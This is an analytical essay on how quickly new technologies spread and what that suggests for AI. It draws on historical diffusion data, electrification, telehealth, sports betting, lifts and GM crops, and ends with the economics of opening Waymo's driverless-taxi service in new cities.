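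Comin and colleagues also found that countries far behind in one technology tended to be far behind in others, even decades later. The countries that trailed most in electricity in 1950 were generally the ones that trailed most in personal computers in 2002. Ireland, Singapore and South Korea were among the exceptions, but the pattern suggests that lasting features of a country, such as its income or institutions, affect how much it uses almost any new technology, probably including AI.

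Fink and colleagues are more optimistic. They find that the gap in intensity of use began to close for technologies invented after 1990, and that developing economies use 4G 35% more intensively than advanced ones. However, all of their post-1990 technologies are mobile networks, and their data measure how many people a network covers, whether or not those people own a phone. The findings are therefore good evidence that networks reached poorer countries quickly, but weak evidence that people there use them as much as people in advanced economies do.

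### Why simple S-curve forecasts fail

Counting how much people use a technology, rather than how many people have it, also changes the shape of its curve. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, use payment cards to explain why. Card payments per person equal the share of people who have a card multiplied by payments per cardholder. The share has to level off because it can't exceed 100%, but payments per cardholder have no such limit.

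Suppose the share of people with a card rises from 40% to 80%, while the average cardholder goes from 50 payments a year to 200. The share of people with a card doubles, but payments per person across the whole population rise eightfold, from 20 a year to 160. Payments can keep growing after everyone who wants a card has one.

This explains why Comin and colleagues found that technologies stop following the logistic curve once researchers measure how intensively they are used. They fitted a separate logistic curve to each technology in each country, excluding technologies in decline and series with too little curvature to fit. The logistic curve described 53% of the remaining 3,921 cases badly. The most common problem, in 1,098 cases, was that the ceiling kept rising, as it did for cars, personal computers, air freight and cash machines. In Tanzania, the curve for cars per person sloped downward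 because the population grew faster than the number of cars.

Comin and Mestieri instead propose the curve used above to estimate lags. Its growth slows to a steady rate rather than stopping at a ceiling.

Simple S-curve forecasts depend on knowing what share of a population will eventually adopt a technology, and early data contain almost no information about this ceiling. When 1% of the population uses the technology, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 20% grows only about 4% more slowly than one with a ceiling of 80%. Ordinary noise would hide the difference. If the ceiling is also rising, even a good estimate of it will soon be out of date.

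S-curves can still work well for the share of people or firms that have adopted a technology, as they did for hybrid corn. But a forecast of AI use based on the number of users will level off too early if existing users keep giving AI more work. It can also make the spread look too sudden if many people try AI within a short time and then take years to rely on it. Both errors matter for predicting economic effects, which depend on how much work AI does.

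### Rebuilding the factory

Industries can take decades to adopt a technology already in use in the same country, as American factories did with electricity. Paul David compared the factories' slow change to the slow effect of computers on productivity in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer".

In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. At first, owners who electrified kept this system and replaced only the steam engine, as *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts. Many factories then used "group drive", in which several electric motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. The larger change was "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole shift to 1880–1930. Electricity reduced the energy needed to drive the machines,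 but Devine considers it more important that factories could produce more with the same capital and labour.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how unit drive changed factories. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building whose walls needed no extra bracing. Owners could arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant, so workers didn't have to carry parts back and forth. Owners could also alter one department without stopping the others.

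An owner with a working steam factory often had good reason not to switch to electricity. Suppose the factory is already paid for and costs $100,000 a year to run. An electric factory would cost $70,000 a year to run, plus $50,000 a year to pay for the new building and equipment, so switching would raise the owner's annual costs to $120,000. If a new steam factory would also cost $50,000 a year to build, someone starting from nothing would choose electricity, at $120,000 a year instead of $150,000. Both owners know that electricity is better and are free to use it, but the one with the steam factory waits until it wears out or the saving from switching grows.

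The first commercial power station opened in New York in 1882. Electricity supplied just over half of the power used in American manufacturing by 1919 and nearly 80% by 1929. Its share rose by an average of about 1.4 percentage points a year before 1919 and about 3 points a year in the 1920s.

Productivity changed far more abruptly. David and Wright report that manufacturing output, relative to the capital and labour used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The acceleration was unusually broad, occurring in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. So a technology that had been spreading for decades had a large effect on many industries within the same ten years.

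David and Wright point to several economic changes that made rebuilding factories worthwhile, though no ban on electric motors had ended. The price of electricity fell substantially after about 1914, as large power stations and regional networks replaced small generators. Investment conditions in the 1920s favoured new factories. Hourly industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, and new factories used labour more efficiently.

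Law played an indirect part. Electricity companies had largely escaped regulation by town governments, which helped them build regional networks. New immigration laws kept labour scarce after the First World War had interrupted migration from Europe. These laws changed costs across the economy, but none of them lifted a ban on something factories wanted to use.

Electrification suggests that a late acceleration doesn't always mean a barrier has fallen. Old equipment and slow reorganisation can delay a technology for decades, and a price change common to many industries can then speed up adoption across them. The gradual view of AI draws on this history, but the effects of electrification came in a decade of rapid change after a long delay, rather than rising smoothly. That decade still gave workers and firms some time to respond, whereas a legal ban can end in a single day.

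### Applying the averages to AI

The 45-year average is a poor forecast for AI. It gives every pair of a country and a technology the same weight, so a small island counts as much as India, and the result doesn't measure the delay that the average person experienced. The samples also include only major technologies that spread widely enough to leave long records in many countries. Leaving out inventions that never caught on makes diffusion look more certain than it was.

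Comin and Hobijn found that differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in how long new technologies took to reach different countries, while differences between countries explained 18%. AI's own characteristics are therefore a better guide to when it will arrive than an average that includes steamships and railways.

AI software avoids several obstacles that delayed those technologies. Countries needed ports for steamships, track for railways, and power stations and wires for electricity, but a chatbot runs on existing devices and networks. The United States accounted for more than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic at launch but about 25% a month later, according to Fink and colleagues.

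The spread of software also depends on access to the networks it runs on. Comin and colleagues reported that in 2002, 51 of 123 countries used the internet less than the United States had in 1993, when web browsers were new. Access has improved enormously since then, but people without a reliable connection still can't use an online chatbot, however quickly it becomes available in their country.

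Electrification is probably a better guide to how AI will spread within firms than the country averages. A company can add a chatbot to its existing procedures in a day, much as factory owners replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. It may gain much more by reorganising its work around AI, which takes longer. But a firm can change its office procedures without waiting for a building to wear out, so a delay of forty years is less likely for office work. Hospitals and factories still face a delay, because their equipment is expensive and mistakes are dangerous.

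None of these averages can show whether AI will spread gradually or in a late jump. A technology that reaches 100 countries at an even pace over 90 years has an average lag of 45 years, and so does one that reaches no country for 45 years and then reaches all 100 at once.

The middle 80% of countries got electricity over a period of 49 years, but they got personal computers within 7 years of each other and the internet within 6. Newer technologies have therefore arrived in different countries closer together in time, so the number of countries that have a new technology is more likely to rise steeply. These figures don't measure how quickly use then grew within each country.

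The method is also badly suited to finding jumps within a country. Comin and Hobijn treat everything that delays adoption, whether a law, a monopoly or a high price, as a single cost. They also assume that a country's lag for each technology stays constant, because the data vary too little to estimate changes in it. Suppose a country bans a technology for 30 years, and use then rises sharply within two years. If the country's records begin when the ban ends, the method will probably assign it one long lag, which looks like slow diffusion. If the records include the years of little use, growth speeds up instead of slowing down, and the country may be left out of the results.

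## What happened when a legal or social barrier fell at once?

Individual cases are a better guide to what happens just after a ban ends than national averages, which show little of it. In four well-known cases, a technology existed in some usable form before law or custom let it spread: video visits with doctors, online betting, lifts without operators, and genetically modified seed. The rise in use took weeks in one case and decades in another.

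### Telehealth after March 2020

In 2001, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, began paying for telehealth, meaning medical appointments by video or phone. For most of the next two decades, patients generally had to live in a rural area and travel to a clinic or hospital for the call. ASPE's *Medicare Beneficiary Use of Telehealth Visits* (2020), a brief from the US health department's research office, reports about 2,000 primary care telehealth visits a week in February 2020, or 0.1% of all primary care visits.

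On 17 March 2020 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announced that it would pay for telehealth anywhere in the country, including in patients' homes. It added 140 services to the list of those it covered by telehealth and accepted phone calls for some of them, while the health department relaxed its enforcement of privacy rules for video calls. In April, doctors held 1.28 million primary care visits a week by telehealth, or 43.5% of all primary care visits.

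Medicare telehealth visits across all kinds of care rose from 860,807 in 2019 to about 53.1 million in 2020, according to Samson, Couture and colleagues (2023) in *Updated Medicare FFS Telehealth Trends by Beneficiary Characteristics, Visit Specialty, and State*. The health department's first count, in CMS's *New HHS Study Shows 63-Fold Increase in Medicare Telehealth Utilization* (2021), was almost the same. The number fell to 37 million in 2021.

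A longer series in CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) counts patients instead of visits. In 2020, 48% of patients who used any service available by telehealth had at least one telehealth appointment. The share fell to 34% in 2021, 29% in 2022, 25% in 2023 and 2024, and 23% in 2025. The series doesn't cover 2019, but the share that year would have been only about 3% even if every telehealth visit had been with a different patient. The share has therefore settled at around half its peak and at least eight times its 2019 level.

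The rule change doesn't explain all of the increase in telehealth, because in the same weeks the pandemic made waiting rooms dangerous for older people. Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover some Medicare patients, helps to separate the two causes because these plans already had wide freedom to pay for telehealth. Samson and colleagues report that telehealth made up less than 1% of visits under those plans before the pandemic, and then rose about as much as it did under traditional Medicare. Freedom to pay for telehealth had evidently not been enough. Samson and colleagues think this was because the plans mostly offered it through national telehealth companies, not through patients' regular doctors. The new rules let those doctors bill for telehealth with many more patients, so the rules probably increased use even among patients whose plans already paid for it.

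Fear of infection doesn't explain all the differences between places either. In April 2020 telehealth accounted for 60% of primary care visits in San Francisco and 57% in New York, although New York had 16 times as many Covid hospitalisations per Medicare patient. The share was 73% in Boston and 38% in Phoenix. ASPE suggests that patients and doctors were more ready for telehealth in some cities than in others.

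After patients returned to clinics, telehealth kept a large share of visits only where it suited the work. Its share of visits to behavioural health specialists, such as psychiatrists and psychologists, was 57% in April 2020 and still 35% at the end of 2021. Among other specialists, it fell from 10% to 1%. The first surge after a barrier falls can therefore exaggerate the deployment gap, because some people use the technology only until they can return to what they prefer.

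Most of the new rules are still temporary. Medicare's cover for many telehealth services lapsed on 1 October 2025 during a government shutdown and was restored retroactively on 12 November, according to KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth*. The current extension runs until the end of 2027. DecisionHealth's *Telehealth claims continue to fall, as eligibility wavers* suggests that the shutdown might explain the dip in telehealth use in 2025, but use had already been falling slowly for years. Fierce Healthcare's *US telehealth utilization climbs 10.1% in Q1, led by mental health visits* reports that telehealth's share of items billed to health insurers nationwide rose from 5.01% in late 2025 to 5.51% in early 2026.

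Medicare mostly refused to pay for telehealth but never banned it. Insurers could hold back medical AI in the same way, even where the law lets doctors use it.

### Online betting after one court ruling

A 1992 federal law stopped most states from authorising sports betting. The Supreme Court struck it down on 14 May 2018 in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*. Only Nevada allowed sports betting before the ruling, while 38 states did in 2024, according to *Searches for gambling addiction help go up after states legalize sports bets* (Riddle, 2025).

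The ruling let each state decide whether to legalise betting, so dozens of state barriers replaced the national one. New Jersey, which had fought the case, opened online betting on 1 August 2018, eleven weeks after the ruling. Other states took years. The following totals include Nevada and are based on the launch dates in Legal Sports Report's *Sports Betting States*.

| End of year | States with online sports betting |
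|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 |
| 2019 | 9 |
| 2020 | 12 |
| 2021 | 17 |
| 2022 | 22 |
| 2023 | 27 |
| 2024 | 30 |

Missouri has since joined. By the end of 2025, 39 states allowed some form of sports betting, including in person, according to *Podcast advertising by online sports betting platforms and alcohol brands, 2024-2025*.

The total rises in a nearly straight line. In an average year from 2019 to 2024, about 13% of the states that still lacked online betting launched it. This is close to the rate in the earlier invented example, where each of 100 separate bans had a 10% chance of ending in any year. The Supreme Court's ruling applied to every state on the same day, but the state decisions that followed were spread out almost as if they were independent.

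The amount of money bet grew faster than the number of states that allowed betting. Americans legally bet $4.9 billion on sports in 2017 and $121.1 billion in 2023, 94% of it online, according to a medical journal study discussed in The Harvard Gazette's *Sports betting worries grow as wagers skyrocket* (2026). The total grew 25-fold over those six years, or about 70% a year, then slowed to roughly 17% a year, reaching $166.94 billion in 2025. These figures overstate how much behaviour changed, because unlicensed websites were taking American bets before 2018 and some of their customers presumably moved to legal ones.

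Betting companies needed little new equipment to open in another state. Arkansas legalised in-person sports betting on 6 November 2018, and betting began nearly eight months later, according to Foley & Lardner's *Online Sports Betting Tracker* (2026). The state legalised online betting on 28 February 2022, and the first service opened five days later. Online betting may have started faster partly because regulators and casinos had already done much of the preparation.

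A large state can move the national total more than several small ones. New York's market opened on 8 January 2022 and is now the biggest. It accounted for more than $2.5 billion of the $16.89 billion that commercial bookmakers earned nationwide in 2025, according to Legal Sports Report's *Sportsbooks Make More Money From Slower Betting Growth In 2025*. Eleven states still have no legal sports betting, including the country's two most populous, California and Texas, where about a fifth of Americans live.

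These last barriers could still fall together. Kalshi runs a prediction-market app where people bet on events such as football games. It argues that its sports contracts are "swaps", a kind of financial contract that federal law governs, and that state gambling laws therefore don't apply to them. *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026) explains how three federal appeals courts have divided on the question. One of them sided with Nevada in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win*. In October the federal government sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. If the Supreme Court takes up the question and agrees with Kalshi, something much like online sports betting would become lawful in all eleven states at once, through an app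 many people already have on their phones. A ruling against Kalshi would leave the state barriers in place and might close the app's sports markets in many states.

### Lifts that kept their operators

According to more detailed histories, lifts without operators caught on much more slowly than the popular story suggests, and the machines themselves were part of the problem. The popular story presents the lift as a machine that worked long before people would use it. In Gizmodo's version, passengers were too frightened to ride alone until New York's lift operators went on strike in 1945. "Everything changed" after the strike, which kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes.

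Engineers were filing patents for push-button lifts by 1887, according to *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series in Elevator World by the architectural historian Lee Gray. In the first of these lifts, passengers opened and closed the doors by hand, and the car answered only one call at a time. That was fine in a private house, but in a busy office one person riding to the twelfth floor would have kept everyone else waiting.

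In the 1920s Otis, the lift manufacturer, introduced "collective control", which let a car pick up everyone going in the same direction. New levelling equipment also let fast cars stop flush with the floor. But as Gray explains, passengers still had to work the doors if there was no operator, and owners of busy buildings typically didn't install this version. Some compromised by having an operator drive the lift at rush hour and letting passengers use the buttons at quiet times.

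Wages already gave owners a reason to switch to automatic lifts. Otis estimated in 1927 that operators for two lifts running day and night cost about $4,000 a year. Where automatic lifts suited the building, owners switched long before the strike. Bernstein reported in *Vertical Traffic* that by 1936 about 800 of the 950 passenger lifts in Queens were automatic, as were nearly 60% of those in the Bronx. Bernstein, writing for the *New York Times*, expected Manhattan to depend on operators for years because automatic lifts were "not suited to skyscrapers".

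Manufacturers overcame that limit around 1950. The Health Care Blog quotes a lift engineer who dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in a Dallas office building. The second date can only be right for large buildings, because Queens already had hundreds of automatic lifts in 1936. Otis said another system, installed in an Illinois insurance company's building, was the first to make self-service practical in busy offices. That system cost only 2.5% more to install than lifts with operators, according to Time's *Goods & Services*.

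Public distrust then delayed the last step, running lifts without operators. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, also by Gray, draws on a 1954 *New Yorker* article. Owners of big new buildings were installing automatic lifts but paying operators to run them until tenants seemed ready to press the buttons themselves. To reassure passengers, manufacturers added recorded voices that asked them to choose a floor or let go of the door, and some cars had a loudspeaker link to an engineer.

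Nine years after the strike, operators in New York were still working in lifts that didn't need them. The strike didn't bring a sudden change, though it may have made owners keener to do without operators. In 1963 the president of the building workers' union put the number of operators in the city at 10,000, down from 35,000 in 1950, a fall of about 9% a year.

### Genetically modified crops in America and Europe

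American farmers began planting genetically modified soya beans commercially in 1996, after federal regulators cleared them. The beans tolerated a common weedkiller, so farmers could spray a whole field without harming the crop. According to the US Department of Agriculture, these varieties covered 17% of the country's soya area in 1997, 68% in 2001 and 94% in 2014.

Federal clearance applied nationwide, and farmers could sow the new seed with the machinery they already had. Because they bought seed every year, they could also try it cheaply on one field and easily switch back. But a farmer can change seed only once a season, and seed companies need time to multiply a new variety, so use rose over several seasons instead of jumping in one.

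Europe had access to the same seeds. The European Union approved MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, in 1998, but governments then stopped approving new genetically modified crops for several years. Since 2015 each member country has been able to ban the cultivation of EU-approved genetically modified crops on its own territory. Seventeen countries and regions of two others soon did so. MON 810 is still the only genetically modified crop grown commercially in the EU, almost all of it in Spain and Portugal.

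The barrier restricts growing genetically modified crops much more than using them. European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported soya, much of it modified. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member countries provisionally agreed on lighter rules for gene-edited plants whose changes could also have come from conventional breeding. Plants with genes from unrelated species, such as MON 810, would stay under the old rules.

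European bans probably held back less planting than the American figures suggest. In Spain, where MON 810 maize has been legal since 1998, it covered only around 30% of the maize area in the mid-2010s. The insect it resists is a serious pest in only some Spanish regions, and farmers elsewhere had little reason to pay extra for the seed. Few farmers in northern Europe would have much use for this maize even if every country there lifted its ban.

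### Why only one total jumped

The table compares the cases on three of the conditions for a jump in total use: a shared trigger, equipment already in place, and supply that can expand.

| Case | Did one trigger free everyone? | Was the equipment in place? | Could supply expand quickly? | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telehealth | Yes, for Medicare payment | Yes | Yes | Visits up 62-fold in a year, then down by a third |
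| Online betting | No, each state still had to act | Yes | Yes | From 3 states to 30 in six years |
| Operatorless lifts | No | No | No, one building at a time | New York operators down 71% in 13 years |
| Modified soya in the US | Yes | Yes | Once a season | From 17% to 68% of the area in four years |
| Modified crops in the EU | No | Yes | Yes | One crop, mostly in two countries |

Telehealth met all the conditions, and it is the only case where the total jumped within months. Betting companies were about as well prepared as doctors, but their trigger removed only the first of two legal barriers. So a national ruling or law is a shared trigger only if it removes the last barrier for many users at once. Even telehealth didn't quite pass this test, since states have their own licensing rules for doctors. Samson and colleagues think these rules may be one reason telehealth's share of visits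 varied from under 2% in Alabama to 6% or 7% in some other states.

The pandemic also left doctors with empty appointments to fill. In-person Medicare visits fell by 179 million in 2020, while telehealth visits rose by 52 million. In an ordinary year, doctors would have had full schedules and patients would have been content to come in, so telehealth use would probably have risen more slowly after the same rule change.

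AI software that runs on people's existing computers would start with the same equipment advantage that telehealth had. Whether its use then jumped would depend on how many other permissions users still needed and whether they had a pressing reason to change how they worked right away.

### The barriers that never fell

These cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened in them, so they show what can happen but not how often. Suppose law or custom blocks 40 technologies. In 30 cases the barrier never falls, in six it falls and use grows slowly, and in four it falls and use jumps. Use therefore jumps in four of the ten cases where the barrier falls, and in only one in ten of all the cases. Someone who collects memorable cases will find the four jumps and may conclude that lifting a barrier normally produces one.

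The lift, the case that writers most often compare with driverless cars, is an extreme example of this problem. Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* reports the economist James Bessen's finding that, of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, automation had eliminated only the lift operator. Complete elimination is a strict test, and automation took over many tasks within the other 269.

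A fairer sample would list the barriers in place on a given date and follow all of them, whether or not they fell. American states come close to this for online betting. Of the 49 that didn't have it when the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban, 29 had launched it by the end of 2024. This sample includes the 20 that hadn't, but it covers only one product. Because it starts on the day the federal ban fell, it also can't show how many federal bans last for decades.

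Barriers usually fall for reasons that can also increase use. Building owners stopped paying lift operators after controls had improved and tenants had got used to the buttons. Legislators in many states legalised betting when they wanted the tax revenue, which they could expect only if many people were ready to bet. In such cases, rising demand or better technology helps to bring the barrier down and would have produced some of the later growth anyway. Comparing use before and after the change therefore overstates the effect of removing the barrier.

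It is also hard to estimate how much use a barrier prevents while it is still in place. We can estimate how much betting New York's ban prevented because the state lifted it and companies then reported how much people bet. Texas still has its ban, so we can only extrapolate from states that lifted theirs, and they may have done so because their residents were keener to bet.

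## What does it take to open a driverless taxi service in one more city?

Unlike an online betting company, a driverless-taxi company has to prepare for each new city separately, even where the law already allows the service. Driverless taxis will probably spread a few cities at a time if that preparation stays expensive, but they could reach hundreds of cities quickly if it becomes very cheap.

### From the first drive to open service

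Waymo starts service in a new city in stages. First, people drive its cars manually. The company began doing this in Sacramento in February 2026 with a fleet of electric Jaguars, to familiarise its system with the city's streets, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The company also makes its HD map, a centimetre-scale map of lanes, kerbs and signals, by driving around with the sensors on.

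Next, the software drives while a trained employee sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready*, the company compares the results with its record elsewhere, looks for anything unusual about the city and adjusts the software if needed. Mapping and supervised testing can overlap. In August 2026, Waymo expected to begin both in Munich within weeks, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

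The company then takes the employee out of the driver's seat, and at first only its own staff ride as passengers. On 8 July 2026 Waymo announced that this stage would soon begin in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. By mid-September it was carrying public riders in all four cities.

The first riders are invited from a waiting list. Service in Las Vegas started with a few dozen vehicles, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. In Dallas, nearly 150,000 people rode by invitation between February and August, when Waymo opened the service to anyone with the app.

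Waymo also enlarges the area it covers. Its first zones in Texas were between 25 and 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). Airports and freeways need separate tests. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone, it was still testing at one of the city's airports and had not started driverless tests on the city's freeways.

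A launch adds a whole city to the count of places served but very little to total use. Suppose, for illustration, that a new city has 50 cars and each gives 20 rides a day. That is 7,000 rides a week, less than 2% of the 400,000 a week that Waymo was already giving in February 2026. Use within the city then grows over months or years as the company adds cars, riders and streets.

Much of the work can come before final approval. San Diego's public radio station reported on 21 August 2026 that Waymo had final approval to start there (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*). Waymo carried its first public riders 11 days later, but it had announced its plans for the city ten months earlier and had spent part of that time testing.

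### What the map is for

An HD map holds much more than the map in a phone. Waymo's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016) mentions the height of kerbs, the width of junctions and the exact position of traffic lights and stop signs. Cars collect this information by sending out laser pulses as they drive. The time a pulse takes to bounce back gives the distance to whatever it hit, and millions of these distances make a three-dimensional picture of the street.

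The car uses the map partly to work out where it is. Satellite positioning can fail, for example between tall buildings, and an error of two metres could put the car in the wrong lane. So the car compares what its sensors detect with the map. If it detects a kerb two metres to its right and a particular traffic light 30 metres ahead, only one spot on the map may fit.

The map also shows the car where the lanes should be in heavy rain or at a complicated junction. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this leaves more of the onboard computer's capacity for new things, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

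Roads change, so a map can be out of date within a month. Waymo's cars use the map as one of several inputs, and an automated system keeps it current. Making the first map is a setup cost. Updating it probably costs less per ride in a busy city, where cars pass each corner many times a day.

According to the same company post, HD maps also give Waymo a head start on validation, which means confirming that the cars drive safely enough in a particular place. A company without the maps would save the cost of making them but might need more test driving before it could remove the human driver.

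### Depots, chargers and fire crews

Electric taxis need a place to charge and people to clean and repair them. Waymo is investing in facilities and staff in Toronto, where it hopes to carry its first riders in 2028. A depot is only partly a setup cost, because the company needs at least one site however few cars it runs, but the number of chargers and cleaners grows with the fleet.

The company can buy cars in proportion to demand and move them elsewhere if business in a city is poor, so they are not a setup cost. A map of Denver is one, because the company can't scale it to demand or use it in another city.

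Firefighters and police officers have to learn how to deal with a car with nobody in it. Before launching in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa in September 2026, Waymo worked with emergency services, officials, and community groups in each city, according to its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). An airport may need its own arrangements. At the Las Vegas airport, passengers meet the cars in dedicated zones at two terminals.

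Some preparations serve many cities at once. Waymo has teamed up with the insurer Allianz Partners to handle insurance and claims across Europe, starting with London and Munich. This should make it easier to insure the service in a third European city.

The cost of local validation should also fall. In 2022 Waymo described how lessons from San Francisco helped in downtown Phoenix, which had similar traffic and construction. By late 2025 it reported having fewer local quirks to deal with in each new city. That is plausible, because a system that has learned to handle trams, snow or hand signals in one city doesn't have to learn them from scratch in the next. But Waymo has an interest in telling investors that expansion is getting easier, and its launch announcements describe the preparations without giving their cost.

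### From Phoenix to Las Vegas

In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo. According to *Waymo*, an unofficial online history of the company, it carried its first invited riders in Phoenix in 2017, started paid service there in 2018 and gave the public its first driverless rides in 2020. Phoenix passengers therefore rode with a safety driver for about three years. In the cities that opened in 2026, Waymo removed the safety driver before letting the public ride.

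Waymo opened its sixth service area, Miami, in January 2026, according to Electrek. On 24 February it opened four more, the first time it had opened four in one day. *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (Liedtke, 2026) lists all ten.

| Date | Areas opened to public riders | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Phoenix | 1 |
| By January 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami | 6 |
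| 24 February 2026 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | 10 |
| April 2026 | Nashville | 11 |
| 1 September 2026 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | 14 |
| 14 September 2026 | Las Vegas | 15 |

After Phoenix, Waymo took about five years to open in five more areas, then about eight months to open in the next nine. It had aimed to start service in over 20 cities during 2026. Detroit and Washington were planned for that year, but neither had opened by the end of October.

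City openings have sped up, though not necessarily because each city has become cheaper to open. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, and Electrek reported that Waymo's factory near Phoenix was working towards a capacity of tens of thousands of cars a year. A company with more money and more cars can open more cities even if each one costs as much as before.

### Is each launch getting quicker?

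If setup is getting easier, the wait between announcement and first ride should shrink. A Bloomberg story in Claims Journal (2026), based on an interview with Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana, reported that the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months. It expects to take much longer in other places, especially where the city or state has no rules for driverless taxis.

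Waymo's *From the road* (2025) announced Denver on 2 September 2025, and Waymo announced Las Vegas two months later. Future Transport News reports that San Diego and Detroit were part of the same announcement as Las Vegas. Tampa followed on about 20 November, going by an earlier post that Herger (2026) links to in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*

| City | Announced | First public riders | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
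| Denver | 2 September 2025 | 1 September 2026 | 12 |
| San Diego | 3 November 2025 | 1 September 2026 | 10 |
| Las Vegas | 3 November 2025 | 14 September 2026 | 10 |
| Tampa | about 20 November 2025 | 1 September 2026 | 9 |
| Detroit | 3 November 2025 | not by 28 October 2026 | more than 11 |
| Sacramento | 5 February 2026 | not by 28 October 2026 | more than 8 |

Denver, San Diego and Tampa all opened on the same day, so the wait between announcement and opening fell from twelve months to nine only because Waymo announced some cities later than others. Leaving out the two cities still waiting would also make launches look faster than they are, because the quickest launches finish first.

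Work on a new city can also begin long before the announcement. Waymo had visited Las Vegas regularly for years before announcing a service there, and it had spent several winters testing in Michigan and upstate New York before it went to Denver. These dates can't show whether setup is getting faster, but they suggest that about ten months is normal where the law is no obstacle.

The wait between the first invited riders and open service is easier to measure and has changed more clearly. Waymo opened its service to everyone in Nashville in June and in three more cities on 14 October.

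| City | First invited riders | Open to everyone | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 24 February 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 5.3 |
| Houston | 24 February 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 5.8 |
| San Antonio | 24 February 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 7.6 |
| Nashville | April 2026 | 25 June 2026 | 2 to 3 |
| San Diego | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 1.4 |
| Tampa | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 1.4 |

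San Diego and Tampa completed this stage in about a quarter of the time Dallas and Houston took. Denver opened to invited riders on the same day as San Diego but wasn't among the cities that opened fully in October, and Las Vegas was still admitting riders gradually a week later. The length of this stage probably depends more on how many cars Waymo can supply than on what it still has to learn about the streets.

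### Driving without an HD map

Some companies are trying to do without detailed maps. Brad Templeton worked on Google's car project in 2010, when its cars depended on such maps and laser sensors. In *Tesla "full" self driving beta is out, I talk about it* (2020), he judged that Tesla's new city-driving software, which used only cameras and minimal maps, was slightly better than what Google had demonstrated ten years before. It could handle a wide variety of urban streets, but it made mistakes, so a driver had to watch it constantly.

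Tesla's driving software, which needs no HD map, can spread with almost no setup because customers already own the cars and the person behind the wheel handles the software's mistakes. The British company Wayve has tested its own system, which doesn't need an HD map either, in about 500 cities. Those tests had a person in the driver's seat, so they are weak evidence that the system could run a taxi service alone.

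A car that does well in short tests across many cities may still make too many mistakes to run without a driver in one. Suppose, for example, that a car makes one dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles on average, and a company tests it for 100 miles in each of 500 cities. There is about a 61% chance that it completes all 50,000 miles without a dangerous mistake. If the company then runs 50 of these cars without drivers in a single city, and each covers 200 miles a day, the fleet will drive 10,000 miles a day and make a dangerous mistake every ten days on average.

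The record so far fits this. In February 2026, more than five years after Templeton's article, Liedtke reported that Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, were still testing in only a few American cities, while Waymo was opening its tenth area. Waymo argues that improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver is a "false summit". Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* presents this as an attack on Tesla. Waymo is not a neutral judge of its competitor's strategy, but it has far more experience of driving with no one at the wheel.

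Even a company that knows a city well may need a long supervised period. Motional began offering supervised rides through Uber in Las Vegas on 13 March 2026, after giving more than 130,000 public rides in total, according to its chief executive, Laura Major (2026). It kept a driver in the car until December, as The Las Vegas Focal's *Uber, Motional Launch Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026) reports.

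Templeton's *Many different approaches to Robocar Mapping* describes a compromise between mapping everything and mapping nothing, in which a car normally drives with an ordinary navigation map and uses detailed maps only in problem areas. If the car could reliably detect when it couldn't handle a situation, the company could map a spot only after a car had pulled over there. This would greatly reduce the cost of mapping, but a driverless taxi might strand a passenger each time it found a new problem area.

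A taxi that drives without maps still needs a local depot, chargers and firefighters who know how to open it. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues more broadly in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying driverless cars safely on a large scale takes more than better AI. The main question is therefore how much of the setup cost comes from mapping, and how much of the rest a more capable system would also make unnecessary.

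### How setup costs can produce a burst

As an invented example, suppose the largest city is worth $200 million to a driverless-taxi company before setup costs, the second largest is worth $100 million, and in general the city ranked *r* is worth $200 million divided by *r*. If setup costs *S* million dollars per city and the company opens in every city worth at least that much, it opens in 200/*S* cities.

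| Setup cost per city | Cities worth opening | Combined worth of those cities |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10 | $586 million |
| $10 million | 20 | $720 million |
| $1 million | 200 | $1,176 million |

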